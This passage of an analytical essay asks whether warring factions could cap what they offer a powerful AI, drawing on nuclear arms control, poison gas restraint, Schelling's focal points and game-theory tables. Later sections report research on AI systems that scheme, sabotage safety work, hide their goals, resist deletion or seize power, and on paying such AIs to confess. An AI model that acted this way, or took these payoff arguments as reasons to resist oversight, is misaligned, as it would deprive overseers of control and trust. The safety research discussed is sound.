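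South Korea was one of the first countries affected by the change. It had sought a plutonium plant from France and reactors from Canada. The United States threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. France agreed to withdraw its offer if it was compensated, the kind of side payment a strong cartel makes. The South Koreans began to back down in January 1976. The case shows how a cartel can close off a buyer's alternatives, but it is weaker evidence about cooperation between enemies, because Washington was mostly pressuring its own allies.

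Gheorghe counts ten states that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2014. Seven did so before 1975, two between 1975 and 1990, and North Korea after 1990. The timing fits the theory that a cartel slows the spread of weapons, but the spread may also have slowed because the states that most wanted a bomb got one first. North Korea and Iran obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was outside the cartel.

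Gheorghe expects a cartel to be hardest to form when great powers are intense rivals, and thinks Washington and Moscow formed one only because their relations had improved. By that reasoning, two factions already at war would be very unlikely to start one, but they might have a better chance of keeping a cap they had agreed on before the war. The nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs, whom Gheorghe quotes, found that the superpowers ran the suppliers' group together without interruption for the rest of the Cold War, including the renewed hostility of the early 1980s.

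### Exceptions for useful allies

Historians disagree about why the superpowers began to cooperate. In Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues' *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of recent work on proliferation, the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China was the main reason, and puts more weight on the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States. Washington could safely share nuclear weapons with its allies while America was out of reach, but wanted tighter control over anything that might start a war once Soviet missiles could hit American cities. Nuti thinks Moscow worried much more about West Germany than about China. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension.

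Coe and Vaynman's account suggests that rivals learn restraint after third parties with new powers have caused them trouble. The superpowers survived that trouble, but factions that had given an AI its own data centres might not get another chance to limit their offers. Nuti's account is more encouraging, because fear of a shared disaster can produce restraint before the disaster happens. Even so, he thinks both governments needed the crises over Berlin and Cuba to see the danger clearly.

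Nuti also argues that both superpowers treated non-proliferation as a luxury and set it aside when something more urgent came up. The United States had opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 it wanted Pakistan's help. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected but would "set that aside for the time being". The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China.

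Russia has made a similar trade during its war in Ukraine. It used to work with the United States on sanctions against North Korea and on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. But according to the Quincy Institute brief, Russia has come to rely on arms from North Korea and Iran, and it now resists efforts to restrain their nuclear programmes. It has also shared more technology with them and supports North Korea's space programme. Russia is relaxing an old limit in return for help from third parties, and a warring faction might do the same to get help from an AI.

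China's rise has made cooperation harder still. Petrovics explains that China stayed out of American and Soviet arms limits because its arsenal was small, but it is now expanding that arsenal and still refuses to negotiate. Russia worries about China as well as the United States, and Washington has approved a $1.7 trillion modernisation programme. A conference to review the NPT ended without agreement in 2022. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026, the month after Petrovics recommended that Washington accept a Russian offer to extend it for a year.

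Petrovics still thinks all three powers would gain from cooperating, since an arms race would be expensive and could lead their neighbours to build bombs too. But that shared interest existed throughout the decline and did not prevent it.

### Two proposed agreements on AI

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the Agent-4 scenario, published *AI 2040*, a plan for an agreement between the United States and China. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the proposal, describes it as basically an arms control deal.

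The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, sets out the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The planners think that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The two countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans.

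Each country would regulate its own companies while the other watched. If the agreement broke down, each could destroy computing power that the other had built under the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to arrange this. Each country could give its rival a kill switch, or build its data centres where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. For example, the Americans might build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada.

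Plan A would limit the autonomy of AI systems as well as their development. The most capable systems would stay inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything those systems did and refer anything suspicious to people. These measures would rule out giving an AI control of its own computing resources and make it hard to relax monitoring in secret.

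But the limits are temporary. Around 2040, the governments give the AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons if they are very confident that the AIs share human goals, while people continue to decide policy. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, a discussion of the scenario, one of its authors says that people should mostly be handing decisions over to the AIs by then. So the two rivals would eventually make a larger concession than any the factions are considering, but together and after years of research.

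*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that it has no procedure for deciding which uses of computing power to allow. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic doubts that either government would leave its economy open to destruction by the other without better rules for settling disputes. Radar can detect a missile launch, but judging whether an AI has become dangerous would depend on experts who often disagree. One side might also destroy the other's computers to gain an unrelated advantage.

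One of the planners replied that they had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. The planner also argued that the country falling behind in AI usually has more reason to want a deal. Such a country can gain from a limit on AI, whereas a faction that is losing on the battlefield and sees AI as its best chance of recovery would give up that chance by agreeing to one. The planner's argument is therefore compatible with the earlier arithmetic, in which a losing faction accepts more risk than a winning one.

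Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, want to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any AI training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025.

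The draft would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise undermine the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years and 3.7 × 10^23 in three, which is below the limit. Inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to monitor the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do such research. Countries that broke the agreement would face sanctions and possibly stronger measures to disrupt their work.

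These limits apply mainly to AI development. A government could obey them and still let an existing system choose targets without human approval. Scher and colleagues want to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, and they acknowledge that once one exists, governments would have to control how people use it, which would take more invasive measures. The warring factions would already have to control use, because the AI whose help they want exists.

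Both proposals are far from adoption. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist, and some specialists think governments should aim for much less. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two countries exchange technical advice on shared problems, such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, without negotiating an arms-control-style deal.

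### Missiles and permissions

A cap on concessions would be harder to check than a limit on missile launchers. A launcher takes months to build, and satellites can photograph it, but a faction could let an AI system act without an officer's approval by changing a setting. The nearest Cold War equivalent was the authority Eisenhower secretly gave some commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without the president's approval. No arms control treaty limited such permissions.

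The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the uses of a trained AI as something verification might cover. In a war, though, checking those uses could show the enemy which targets the AI was working on. Coe and Vaynman argued that states often reject arms control because inspections that would expose cheating would also expose military secrets. Without good inspections, a ban may restrain only the side that obeys it, as when the Soviet Union secretly kept a large biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban.

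Control of data centres would be the easiest concession to include in a cap. Large data centres are hard to hide, and an enemy might notice if a faction withdrew its guards or gave up its power to shut one down. But the missile agreements suggest that the factions would compete by offering the AI whatever the cap left out. They might deny the AI control of its data centres while giving it more and more freedom to fight.

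CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, found that such cooperation is more likely to last when leaders do not worry about who gains more, when they take a long view, and when cheating is hard to conceal. Two factions at war would usually not meet the first two conditions, since each wants to beat the other and may not expect to survive a defeat. They might meet the third if the cap covered only data centres.

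Warring rivals would also have more to gain by cheating than the superpowers did. No country that wanted a bomb could offer Washington or Moscow victory over the other. India could offer contracts and goodwill, and Pakistan could offer help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan's help was enough for Washington to set aside its objections to the country's bomb program. An AI that could decide the war would have far more to offer than India or Pakistan did.

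## The view that self-interest is enough without a treaty

Some people think enemies can manage without a treaty because an AI that could decide a war might also be too dangerous for either side to empower. They argue that no government wants to hand its weapons or data centres to a system it cannot control, so each side will hold back for its own sake as long as it expects the other to do the same.

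The payoff table in the first section does not support this view, because a faction does best there by granting alone. But that table uses a 10 percent risk of catastrophe after one grant and 25 percent after two. If both factions believe the risks are 40 and 60 percent, and everything else stays the same, a lone grantor can expect 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 48, and its rival 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 12. If both grant, each can expect 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20.

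| | B withholds | B grants |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 50, 50 | 12, 48 |
| **A grants** | 48, 12 | 20, 20 |

If B withholds, A gets 50 by withholding and 48 by granting, so it withholds too. If B grants, A gets 20 by granting and 12 by withholding, so it grants too. Mutual withholding and mutual granting are both stable, since neither faction can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them could leave to catch a hare.

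A faction would still have to be quite sure that its enemy would withhold. If it puts the chance of that at p, it can expect 50p + 12(1 − p) from withholding and 48p + 20(1 − p) from granting, so withholding is better only when p is above 0.8. A faction that is only 75 percent confident should therefore grant, even though it would prefer that both withhold.

As the first section showed, a faction is no longer tempted to grant alone once the risk from a single grant reaches 37.5 percent. For a faction that counts catastrophe as a loss of 100 instead of zero, the threshold is about 17 percent. In both cases, factions act on the risk they believe in, whatever the true figure is.

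Restraint without a treaty fails if even one faction is unworried. If A puts the risks at 40 and 60 percent but B puts them at the original 10 and 25, B expects 72 from granting alone and will grant regardless of what A does. If A knows this, it will grant too. A faction that is losing the war is also hard to restrain. In the second section's example, such a faction gained by granting at any risk below 60 percent, so believing the risk was 40 percent would not stop it.

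### Winning a race and losing control

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states racing to build superintelligence face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They begin with two assumptions that supporters of such a race already make: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and act mainly to survive. If both are true, they argue, the race would endanger the winner as well as the loser.

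A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres and chip factories of the state leading in AI while it still could. The leader would need good security to stop the other state from stealing its work and erasing its lead, but that security would give the other state more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which cites this argument, warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

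Katzke and Futerman also point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could defeat its owner's as well. It would have to improve very quickly to gain such a large lead, leaving its developers little time to work out how to control it. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to overpower the rest of their country, for example in a coup.

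Factions already at war have less reason to worry about starting one, but they would still face the other dangers. How much these dangers should restrain a faction depends on how strong the AI is. A system that could win the war by itself could probably also overthrow the government it had helped. But an AI might raise a faction's chance of victory from 50 to 80 percent without being able to defeat that faction afterwards. Leaders could reasonably fear such a system much less, and that fear would then do little to restrain them.

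Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a frightened government races anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese supremacy as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. They would hold back if they thought the chance of China building it was below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore still want a way to verify that neither side is building superintelligence, so they do not claim that self-interest is enough.

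### How worried both sides would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad losing control would have to seem before states chose to pause. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide once whether to pause work on superintelligence or race towards it. A state that pauses can still win later, and if it does, its AI is safe. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

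The result depends on how far ahead the frontrunner is, how much better it is to win than to lose, and how uncertain both states are about whether anyone can build superintelligence. It depends most on how harmful losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe victory at 1 and allow the harm from losing control to be much greater.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, defeat is worth nothing and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model). A state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82 percent of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is the harm from losing control, compared with 0.5 if both pause. Racing alone stops being worthwhile once C exceeds about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, however, a state does better to pause only once C exceeds about 8.9. Both states therefore race when C is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever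 the other does when C is above 8.9. Between those figures they are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

The formulas give lower thresholds if uncertainty is greater or if victory matters less:

| Two equally capable states | Racing alone stops paying when C exceeds | Pausing is best whatever the rival does when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
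| Low uncertainty, defeat worth nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Uncertainty doubled to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Defeat worth 0.3 instead of nothing | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Unequal states may choose differently. Suppose uncertainty is low, defeat is again worth nothing, and the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. The laggard can raise its chance from 12 percent to 38 percent by racing alone. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion, and it matches the earlier arithmetic for a faction losing a war.

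In one respect, the factions might find it easier to hold back than these states do. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, so a second racer raises the risk only from about 12 percent to 15 percent. In a war, each faction's concession might add another AI that could escape control. A second concession could then be much more dangerous, so a faction would have less reason to follow its enemy.

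Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control as harmful. They cite polls, including one in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the official action that followed expert warnings in 2023. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries signed a declaration at a summit in Britain, and several governments set up safety institutes. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any leader considers losing control 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Official concern can also fade. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

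The model also assumes that both states agree on the cost and that each government acts as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election might make a choice that hurts the country in the long run. They present self-interest as necessary for a moratorium and say that states might also need ways to check on each other.

### Limits that enemies can find without talking

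In a stag hunt, both sides want the same outcome, but each needs a reason to expect the other to cooperate. That expectation can be hard to establish during a war, when enemies may refuse to talk or may not believe each other. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, explains how they might establish it.

Schelling asked people how they would meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place or a time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Their only reason to prefer these answers was that each expected the other person to expect them. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*.

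Schelling used *tacit bargaining* to mean bargaining with little or no communication, including between people who want different things. In one of his puzzles, two commanders must each send troops to a line on a map without consulting the other. If the lines overlap or leave a gap, the armies fight, which both want to avoid. Of the 43 people who tried the puzzle, 28 drew their line along the river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines. The river might give one army the poorer half of the map, but its commander would do worse by choosing a fairer line that the enemy had no reason to choose.

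A focal point also gives each side a place to stop. Schelling wrote that if a negotiator who has demanded 60 percent drops to 50, the other side may believe this is the final offer, but if the negotiator drops to 49, the other side will expect further concessions. He concluded that tacit agreements need limits that differ from the alternatives in kind rather than degree.

This is why "none" is easier to hold to than "a little". A rule that allowed some poison gas would raise questions about how much, where and against whom, and enemies who could not talk would probably answer them differently. "No gas" leaves much less to settle, as does the first section's example of a ban on AI-controlled data centres. Two factions would have more trouble with a rule against autonomous weapons. Navies already have ship defences that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, so "none" is no longer available,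 and each side would have to guess which exceptions the other had in mind.

One side can sometimes create a focal point by itself. Schelling imagined two people in a plane, one of whom remarks that if he had to meet somebody on the ground, he would head for the highest hill. If they later have to parachute out separately, both will probably go there, even if the listener hates climbing. A faction could similarly announce a limit and keep to it without waiting for a reply. But Schelling did not think enemies would always find a limit in time, and he warned that one side might refuse to discuss limits to make war more frightening. A faction might likewise want its enemy to believe that it would let its AI do anything.

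### Poison gas in the Second World War

The armies fighting in Europe during the Second World War held large stocks of poison gas and hardly used it on the battlefield. Schelling discussed this again in *Arms and Influence*, a later book excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). He thought each side held back on condition that the other did, and only the threat of retaliation enforced the understanding. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of chemical weapons. Schelling thought the ban could not explain the restraint by itself, but it gave both sides a rule they could keep if they wanted to.

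Armies also had practical reasons to dislike gas. Its effect depended on the weather, and it forced soldiers to fight in masks and contaminated ground they might need to cross. The German army relied heavily on horses, which were hard to protect. Commanders who planned fast offensives had little use for a weapon that would slow them down. An AI that acts without waiting for approval would make an army faster, so officers might be much less reluctant to use it.

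Germany may have held back partly because its leaders wrongly believed the Allies could retaliate with nerve agents. German chemists had discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936, and the Allies had nothing like it. But Otto Ambros, a chemist who oversaw tabun's production, later said he had told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, and in larger quantities.

Britain was ready to break the rule when it feared defeat. In 1940, its commanders planned to use mustard gas on the beaches if Germany invaded. In July 1944, as German flying bombs fell on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate with gas. Germany did not use gas on the battlefield as it collapsed in 1945, which counts against the idea that a losing side will try anything. But its cities were exposed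 to Allied bombers by then, and gas offered little hope of reversing the outcome. A losing side would be more tempted by an AI that could turn the war around.

Governments did use gas against people who could not retaliate, and neither law nor conscience stopped them. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol, but it dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936. Japan had signed the protocol without ratifying it, and after 1937 it used irritant gases and later mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent, in China, which had little ability to respond in kind. After President Roosevelt threatened in June 1942 to retaliate if Japan continued, Japan went on using gas in China, though hardly at all against American forces. Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas in its extermination camps while its army refrained from using it in battle.

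The factions could make a similar threat to each other. In the stag-hunt table, a faction whose enemy has granted a concession raises its own payoff from 12 to 20 by granting one too, and cuts the enemy's from 48 to 20. It would have good reason to carry out the threat if it found out about the concession in time. Soldiers usually knew when the enemy had used gas on them, but a faction might not know that its enemy had removed an approval requirement.

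A rival could also mistake an accident for a breach. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship at the Italian port of Bari. It was carrying mustard gas that the Allies had brought in case they needed to retaliate, and the gas killed dozens of people. If the gas had drifted over German troops, their commanders might have thought the Allies had used gas first.

### The American and Chinese statements

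The United States and China are not at war, but their leaders have begun to state limits on military AI without negotiating a treaty. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, but they announced no inspections or penalties. The limit is close to the kind Schelling recommended, since it allows no exceptions. Neither government gave up much by accepting it, because neither was known to want an AI that could launch nuclear weapons by itself.

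Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. They would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two official announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use almost the same words, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

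Such a channel could keep a malfunction from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either government may let an AI do. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. Public remarks are a poor guide to private beliefs, but if Trump means what he says, the United States could resemble the unworried faction that grants whatever its rival grants.

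Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He added that competition between the two countries would not affect this, though he wanted American companies to keep their lead. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

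Bessent did not cite a written text. China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military operations, only Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump rejected global regulation of AI around the same time, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

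The understanding could still be useful without a signed text. If China does not dispute Bessent's description, it could become a focal point, like the remark about the highest hill. But Bessent described the limit in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. He did not explain what makes an operation major, or whether the human must approve each action or could simply watch. An officer who ordered a week of drone attacks and left an AI to choose every target would satisfy the second description but not the first.

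## The view that AI systems should be offered terms

Bessent described a limit on what governments may let AI systems do, but some researchers are more interested in what people could safely give such systems. An AI with goals of its own can compare what it gets by cooperating with what it might get by seizing power. If two factions agree to give it nothing, it has little reason to cooperate with either.

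### Why both sides would strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) makes this argument with a game between humans and an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. The AI can predict how people will respond to its actions, and it is moderately powerful, meaning it could win or lose a fight with humanity. The law treats it as its owner's property. A company would benefit from replacing an AI that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent, and the police and courts would back the company if the first AI resisted. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to act first.

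In the game, each side either attacks or ignores the other. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or keeping it under total control. For the AI, it means doing whatever stops people from pursuing their own goals. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

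This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the factions face over concessions, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs for illustration and acknowledge that other assumptions could turn the game into a stag hunt.

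Promising not to delete the AI is an unreliable remedy. Suppose the promise makes an obedient AI 1,500 better off and the humans 1,500 worse off. The AI then obeys, because it gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by fighting, and the humans get 3,500 by exploiting it. But Salib and Goldstein show that a modest change in the payoffs can ruin this arrangement. If attacking a passive opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans who give up enough to make the AI obey keep less than 3,000. They would do better to leave the AI alone, but the AI would then do better to attack. Such a promise is also hard to believe, since humans lose whatever the AI gains and would be tempted to break the promise.

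Trade is different because both sides gain. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce that contract, but it could not enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, because the court might not survive if the AI broke the promise. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring.

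This calculation counts a gain in the distant future as much as one today. More deals can make up for discounting only if the discounting is very slight, though Salib and Goldstein say that they generally would. If each side values the next deal at 99 percent of the present one, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 300, far short of 5,000. That 99 percent is the *discount factor*, and it would have to exceed 99.94 percent for trade to beat attack. A 1 percent chance after each deal that the arrangement collapses has the same effect, so small trades would be a weak reason for peace in a war, when a government could fall within months.

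### Why the two sides might not reach a bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks why humans and AIs might fail to agree on one. If each side has an even chance of winning and the war destroys 20 percent of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of the original resources from fighting. Both should therefore prefer any settlement that gives each side more than 40 percent.

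No such settlement exists if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects a 56 percent share from fighting, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because nobody has fought an AI before and test scores are a poor guide to military strength. Both sides also have reason to bluff.

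Even if humans and an AI agree about the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a bargain. An AI that is growing stronger could demand better terms later, so humans have reason to fight while they can still win. Some bargains also shift power themselves. Goldstein cites the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have had a decisive military advantage. An off-switch raises the same problem, because accepting one immediately weakens the AI.

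The factions' three concessions are bargains of this kind. A faction that gives an AI data centres of its own also gives it the means to demand more. Money that someone else holds for the AI would do much less to change who would win a fight. Goldstein's remedies include limiting the growth of AI capabilities and, as in his work with Salib, giving AIs property and contract rights so that both sides have more to lose from war.

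### Deals with weaker systems

People could also make offers to AIs that are still too weak to fight. *Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, concerns AIs that hide their goals and secretly work against their developers. It opens with a fictional AI in 2028 that sabotages safety research but never finds a good chance to take over. Nobody discovers its disloyalty, and a stronger successor takes over. The company might have prevented the takeover by offering the first AI compensation for confessing.

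Under the proposal, the company would donate money to a foundation and earmark it for that AI. The AI and the foundation's trustees would decide how to spend it, provided the spending did no harm. They might give it to a cause the AI favoured or buy computing time for the AI to work out what it wants. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

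In return, the AI would stop sabotaging its developers' research, report any security holes it knew about, and show the developers how it could deceive them. It would also reveal any signals its copies use to cooperate in secret. The company could confirm a security hole at once, but it might not learn for years whether the sabotage had stopped.

Redwood Research thinks these early AIs might accept because their alternatives are poor. Each has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and a newer model will soon replace it. The older AI could help its successor take over, but the successor might have different goals and has promised it nothing. Some AIs might also want things that people could provide with little sacrifice, such as progress on animal welfare.

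An earlier proposal, *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, includes a formula for the AI's choice. In simplified form, the AI should cooperate if C × p is greater than T × d. C is the value it puts on its payment, and p is the chance that humans stay in control if it cooperates. T is the value it puts on an AI takeover, and d is how much its betrayal would raise the chance of one.

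Suppose the payment is worth 10 to the AI and a takeover 100, and humans have an 80 percent chance of staying in control and making the payment. The offer then has an expected value of 8. A weak AI that could raise the chance of a takeover by only 1 percentage point would gain 1 by trying, so it cooperates. An AI that could raise it by 10 points would gain 10, so it refuses. This is a problem for the factions, because an AI that could decide a war may already be too strong to accept the deal.

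### Whether people would pay

The weak AI also refuses if it sees only a one in ten chance of being paid, because the offer is then worth 0.8 to it. An AI is not a legal person and can't sue. This is one reason for the foundation, whose trustees could make contracts on the AI's behalf. People could offer more to make up for the AI's doubts, but Redwood Research points out that an implausibly large offer might be even harder to believe.

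An AI would have good reason to doubt an offer. According to Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and developers control much of what those systems see. A real offer could therefore look like another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that a company choose a special phrase, normally block outsiders from using it, and never lie to an AI in a message that contains it. In a war, though, an enemy who managed to send the phrase could use it to make false offers. A faction that meant to pay might also lose the war and have nothing to pay with.

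Transformer's 2026 article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* described the field working on these deals as a few dozen people who all know each other. They are still unsure whether a deal made in one conversation would bind other copies of the same model, or whether AIs want anything that people could offer.

In one experiment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. Sometimes they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and they paid the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections to Fish did, so the experiment is weak evidence that payment works.

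Payment could also backfire, because an AI that expects $5,000 for each proof of its own scheming has a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. Salib told Transformer that confessing could also leave the AI worse off, since its developers might respond by modifying it or keeping it out of use. He still favours more experiments, because nobody knows yet what will work.

### The danger of refusing everything

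A bidding ring can safely offer a homeowner a poor price because the worst the owner can do is keep the house. An AI that can fight could respond to poor terms by fighting. Salib told Transformer, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of seizing power if it tries. It values success at 100 and puts no value on failing or on serving until someone replaces it. If both factions offer it nothing and plan to replace it after the war, trying to seize power is worth 10 to it and cooperating is worth nothing. If one faction instead sets up a fund that the AI values at 30 and thinks it has an even chance of receiving, cooperating is worth 15, so the AI does better to cooperate.

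Another objection to refusing everything is that some AIs may have interests that count morally. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough to have such interests or whether a being must also feel pleasure or pain, and nobody has a reliable test for either in an AI. If some AIs do have them, an agreement to offer them nothing would resemble the truce of 423 BC, which left runaway slaves with nowhere to go. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* argues that an AI that doesn't want its work should get a decent way out, such as an "easy retirement" in which it runs slowly in a secure environment.

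Salib and Goldstein would rather not base AI rights on welfare, because AI welfare is so uncertain and people have a poor record of making sacrifices for other species, as factory farming shows. But Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research told Transformer he thought people should do nice things for AIs when they are easy and plausibly helpful, even without knowing whether AIs are conscious.

### Capping the kind of payment

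Defenders of a cap can answer both objections by limiting the kind of offer instead of its size. The factions care more about avoiding a disaster than saving money, so they could forbid offers of autonomy, looser oversight or control of computing resources, and still allow safer ones, such as money held in trust for the AI or a promise to preserve a copy of it.

Schelling's work suggests that enemies would find a limit on the kind of payment easier to recognise than a limit on the amount. They would probably keep competing in whatever the limit allowed, as the superpowers did with warheads. That might be an advantage here, since the offers still allowed would be the safer ones.

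Money can buy some of what the cap forbids. Salib and Goldstein's scheme would break the cap, because an AI with property could rent computers to use as it liked. They accept that the AI might also buy weapons or influence, and that giving it rights could postpone a conflict until it was strong enough to win easily. They would therefore deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves, or to keep their activities private. They also suggest making AIs report how they use their computing power. A peacetime regulator might be able to enforce such rules, but a faction at war couldn't easily check whether its enemy was enforcing them.

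Money in trust is safer because the trustees can refuse to spend it. But the AI might ask them to fund a political movement to free AIs, and the trustees of a very large fund might become too eager to please the AI. The factions would have to limit the size of the fund or freeze it until the war ended, so they could not ignore amounts altogether.

A promise to preserve the model is harder for the AI to abuse, because it can't use a stored copy of itself to hire people. Storing the copy also costs so little that people would have little reason to break the promise. But the promise would be worthless to an AI that didn't care whether it survived.

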